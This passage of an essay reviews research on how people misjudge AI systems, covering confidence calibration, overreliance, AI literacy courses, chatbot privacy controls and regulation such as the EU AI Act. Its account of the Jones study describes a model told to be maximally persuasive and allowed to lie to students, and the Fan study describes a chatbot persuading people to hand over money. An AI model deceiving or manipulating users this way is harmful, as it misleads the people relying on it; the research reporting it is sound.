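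The researchers scored these confidence estimates by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.6. In a second experiment, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right from wrong.

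In that second experiment, 179 people read answers containing phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident in answers with surer phrasing. To simulate a chatbot that expresses the right amount of doubt, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

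However, the participants did not answer more questions correctly. The questions were hard, and knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. When participants replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Honest wording would probably be more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a specialist.

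Other studies suggest that the form of the information matters. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact words. It also reports that explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources had a more balanced effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a model's probability recovered from 37.5% of its errors on a set of puzzles, while people who read an explanation written by a language model recovered from 16.2%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and neither kind of information improved overall accuracy.

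A chatbot also has to put its probability into words without distorting it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities matched its accuracy best. How often it repeated an answer over several attempts came second, and phrases such as "probably" came third. The percentage it stated in its reply was the worst match, although it looks the most precise to a user.

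The same team asked speakers of seven languages how confident a model seemed when it used various phrases. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into phrases meant to express very low confidence than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers read less into high-confidence phrases. Only seven to ten people per language gave usable ratings, so a few unusual readers could have influenced these results. Still, a company that tests its wording only in English has little reason to assume that it works in other languages.

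### Judging a system by a few answers

People usually try a system on a few tasks and then decide what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this kind of reasoning. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used it to simulate how people would judge eight models.

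Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if they relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst if they required 99% confidence because mistakes would have serious consequences. The differences at 99% were small, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and newer models may do better. GPT-4 did worst there because a few impressive answers can lead people to expect success on questions that the model gets wrong, which could happen with any model.

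Vafa and colleagues express this as a formula. If h(x) is the share of a person's questions that are question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it does not, then

performance in use = sum over all x of h(x) × t(x)

An ordinary benchmark tests a model on a mix of questions fixed in advance. In real life, the mix depends on what people believe the model can do. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. The same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and divides their questions equally between the three subjects, so it is wrong a third of the time. The second model makes more mistakes in use even though it is more capable.

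People misjudge AI systems by applying a rule that works well for humans, since a person who can do advanced calculus can nearly always do basic calculus. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes research in which participants assumed that questions hard for humans would also be hard for a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

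### When experience helps

Regular use corrects such beliefs only if people find out when the system was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. During the first four discussions, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students saw the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth discussion, the model always argued against the student's own answer.

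The model persuaded 95% of students in the group where it had always been right, 80% where it had been right half the time, and 61% where it had always been wrong. About 40% would have changed their answers by chance, because the researchers had picked a last question that each student was unsure about. Most students in the group where the model had always been wrong accepted its next argument even though they had noticed its record. Asked how often the model said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, students gave an average of 5.6 when it had always been wrong and 3.0 when it had always been right.

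Jones and colleagues report that students who received feedback followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and students did not learn to tell the two kinds of model apart. The researchers made these experiments deliberately severe by telling the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowing it to lie. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, but its users also get less feedback than the students did.

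People can learn to correct for an AI system's overconfidence or underconfidence when feedback is immediate and clear. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI system had correctly named the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots. They could base their judgements only on the system's stated confidence, and after each one they learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten when the system was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident.

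Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation. If c is the confidence that the system states and v is the chance that the person gives it of being right, then

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the system and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. After each trial, the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to how wrong their expectation was. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69. With these values, a stated confidence of 50% gives v = 65%, and 10% gives v = 29%. People's initial trust was therefore higher than the system's stated confidence, at least when that confidence was low.

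Participants had much more trouble with a system that was usually wrong when it sounded sure and right when it sounded unsure. In this group, 44% never learned the pattern well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

This is a laboratory result, and few everyday tasks resemble the one in the experiment. Programming comes fairly close, because faulty code often fails as soon as it is run. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the outcome and still not know whether the advice caused it. Tesla drivers also get feedback too rarely. For such tasks, more experience alone is unlikely to produce good calibration.

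### What a short course can do

Teaching could make up for some of this missing feedback. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between replies, while a score shows how their loss or reward changes. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to this tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each person to give to charity, to hand over money for no stated cause, or to book a particular hotel.

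People who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in the video group. The odds that the chatbot persuaded them were 42% lower. If the chatbot persuaded half of the people who didn't take the tutorial, it would persuade about 37% of those who did. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%.

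This is better evidence than a quiz score because it measures a decision, but people who resist a chatbot's persuasion have not necessarily judged it accurately, since giving to charity may be a good decision and the hotel it recommended may have been suitable. The tutorial also taught people about manipulation, so the result does not show that learning how training works made the difference. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, but *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) notes that the effects of similar teaching about misinformation weaken after about 13 days without a reminder, and calls for trials that record how people use AI after a delay.

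Results from other courses conflict. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 trial in which a short course did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Some courses may work better than others, so one success is not good evidence that AI lessons work in general.

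Knowing more about AI may also make people less eager to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies that found this, including a comparison of 27 countries and a survey of students' willingness to use AI for assignments. People who knew less were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe at it, though on average they thought it less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did, and feared it more.

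For tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, the pattern reversed and better-informed people were keener to use AI. The studies on knowledge did not involve any teaching, so they cannot show that a course would reduce use. A reduction could be good or bad, depending on which uses people gave up. A school that judges its AI lessons by how much pupils use chatbots afterwards will learn little about whether pupils use them well.

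### Lights, switches and labels

A light on a device can show people what the device is doing at that moment, without any teaching. Smart speakers light up when they start sending audio, but most accidental activations last only a few seconds, so they are easy to miss. If the light stays on for six seconds, someone who glances at the speaker once every two minutes will notice about one activation in 20.

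A light also doesn't show how long the company will keep the recording, which speaker owners most often got wrong. A mute switch avoids part of this problem, because a company cannot keep sound that the microphone never picked up. The best kind cuts the microphone's power. A button that only instructs the software to stop listening depends on the software working properly, and owners can't easily tell the two apart.

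Labels can describe how data is stored and later used, but an accurate label can still mislead, as when the Marine Corps called the GPS in fitness trackers "receive-only". A label such as "saves your route and sends it to your phone" would have led people to ask a better question about security. Companies could test a label by asking buyers what the device will do in a particular situation, since people may recognise a phrase without being able to predict what the device will do.

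### Privacy controls in chatbots

Chatbot settings have the same problem with wording. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine common privacy and security controls. The study described these controls to 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person rated how each of four controls would affect their willingness to use a chatbot and how protected they would feel.

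The table compares five of the controls with the option to delete a conversation. A figure of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deletion.

| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot | Feeling of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Require a second proof of identity at login | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Turn memory between chats on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 |
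| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Process chats only on the device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The figures greater than 1 could easily be due to chance. The others show that people preferred deletion to controls that may protect them better. For example, if a chatbot runs entirely on someone's phone, the company never receives the conversation, whereas deletion requires the user to trust the company to erase its copy.

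Of the roughly 157 people who saw the "local-only processing" control, 33, or about one in five, expressed confusion about it. One thought it let them continue a conversation on another device, another that it made the chatbot faster, and a third that it controlled whether the chatbot could use knowledge from the cloud. The true share of confused people is probably higher, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more questions about what the controls did.

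Some of the low ratings came from people who understood local processing and reasonably expected a less capable chatbot, since a phone cannot run the largest models.

The training opt-out, by contrast, made many people think of a danger they had not considered. Some feared that their words would appear in other users' conversations even if they opted out, and one was unsure whether training changed only their own chatbot or everyone's. An opt-out that works keeps new chats out of training, so the people who felt least protected by it were underestimating its effect.

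Kwesi and colleagues recommend describing what a control does for the user, for example "Your conversations never leave your device", with technical details available for those who want them. This should help, but the study tested companies' current wording, not the suggested replacement. Clearer wording would also do little for the 34% of participants who doubted that the controls would work as promised. Their doubt was reasonable, because nobody can confirm from a settings page that a company has erased a file.

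The ratings record what people said they would do with an imagined chatbot. Misunderstandings could still have serious effects, since about a third of participants said privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open. If they overestimate what a control does, they may reveal things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

### Testing before making a rule

Organisations have options that individual users lack, including the option to test a device before they ban it. Suppose a ban costs C, and p is the probability that the device has the ability people fear. A conclusive test that costs T lets the organisation avoid an unnecessary ban, which saves on average

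(1 − p) × C − T

If a ban on a chatbot would cost a company $1 million in lost work, and there is a 10% chance that the fear behind it is justified, a $50,000 test saves $850,000 on average, because there is a 90% chance it will show that the ban is unnecessary. The Canadian test of the Furby was useful to hospitals for the same reason. This calculation doesn't apply when no test can be conclusive, as at the NSA. It also holds only while the device stays the same, so a company that approves a chatbot has to check again when the product or its terms change.

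An organisation can check the wording of a rule even more easily. Lin proposes questions such as where a product stores data, who can see each copy and whether the company reuses the data for training. Two publishers' policies warn that some models lack information about events after a certain date. Lin would have the publishers ask whether the particular product searches for current information and how authors checked its output. These questions are sensible given how the products work, but Lin did not test whether asking them helps organisations write better rules.

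Independent evaluators can measure what an ordinary buyer cannot, but the buyer needs to be able to understand their results. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on a well-known benchmark would mean to an everyday user, and suggests simpler summaries of how well a model is likely to perform. The formula from Vafa and colleagues suggests a further improvement, in which an evaluator could let people try a model for ten minutes, ask which tasks they would now give it, and test it on those. A model that people wrongly trusted with tasks would score badly, even if it did well on a fixed list of questions.

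### Rules about what companies say

Companies have little commercial reason to correct a belief that helps them sell. Tully and colleagues advise firms they may benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it, and warn that explaining the technology could reduce its appeal. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) acknowledges that emphasising the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate it.

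Laws against false advertising work against this incentive. The Cox Media Group order, for example, forbids the company to misrepresent how it collects voice data. Such an order stops a particular claim, but regulators rarely measure whether public beliefs change afterwards. The best reason to expect some effect is the experiment on the names of driver assistance systems, in which the name alone changed what people thought was safe.

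Critics often object to human-like descriptions of AI, such as saying that a model "thinks". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 815 responses from US adults who read articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or neutral terms. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on matters such as job losses, safety testing and who is responsible for harm. Separate articles warning of disaster did change readers' views, so the experiment was able to detect a shift.

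Hou and colleagues did not ask what people thought AI could remember or sense, and their participants read a few articles, which is different from years of exposure. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting a model as a companion affected the mental capacities people attributed to it. The two results are compatible because calling a product a companion suggests what it is for, while the articles in Hou's study gave the same facts in different words. Regulators should therefore focus on claims about what a product can do and not regulate the choice of verbs.

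As originally adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act also required companies that supply or use AI systems to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Trials of short courses offer only weak support for this requirement, because their results conflict and nobody knows how long the benefits last. A company that gives every employee an hour's training may still not know whether they check a chatbot's answers. It would learn more by putting known errors into practice tasks a month later and counting how many its staff caught.

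The Act also requires chatbot makers to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reliably make it less persuasive. The requirement may still be worthwhile because it prevents people from mistaking a machine for a person, but it does little to protect them from false answers.

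A third duty requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to tell customers in the instructions how accurate the system is and where it may fail. This is closer than the first two duties to what the experiments on confidence suggest would help. The 2026 amendment postponed the duty until December 2027, so it is too early to know whether customers will read the instructions or act on them.

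### Whether users should have to know

The main objection to teaching and labelling is that they make users responsible for problems companies created. If a chatbot keeps sensitive chats because the user misread a setting, the company can say the setting was available. Kwesi and colleagues see this danger in the AI policy framework the Trump administration published in March 2026. It relies on parents to protect children through "account controls", and would shield developers from liability when other people misuse their products. The researchers argue that such a policy assumes people understand the controls, which many of their participants did not.

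Design changes can protect people without correcting their beliefs. Among participants asked about the training opt-out, 14% had used one for emotional conversations. If 100 people objected to training and only 14 opted out, the company could still train on the other 86 people's chats. Turning training off by default would protect all 100, including any who didn't know they could opt out. Similarly, limiting Autopilot to suitable roads would not depend on drivers heeding a warning.

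Defenders of user education can reply that safe defaults and accurate beliefs complement each other. A user who misunderstands a safe default may switch it off, perhaps because they think local processing only makes the chatbot slower. If ten of the 100 people in the example turned training back on by mistake, a clearer explanation might reduce that number to five. The default prevents most of the mistakes, and the explanation prevents some of the rest.

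Some settings also have no default that suits everyone. Many participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues wanted a chatbot to remember them so they would not have to explain their troubles again, while others wanted it to forget. A second login step protects someone whose partner searches their phone, but it may deter a person in distress who needs help quickly. A company cannot tell which users need which setting, so it has to let them choose, and they can choose well only if they know what the setting does.

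Companies should first make a protection the default when most people would want it and would give up little to have it. Users then have fewer decisions to make, and companies can explain those properly. A company remains responsible for its product even when users are better informed, as the verdict against Tesla showed.
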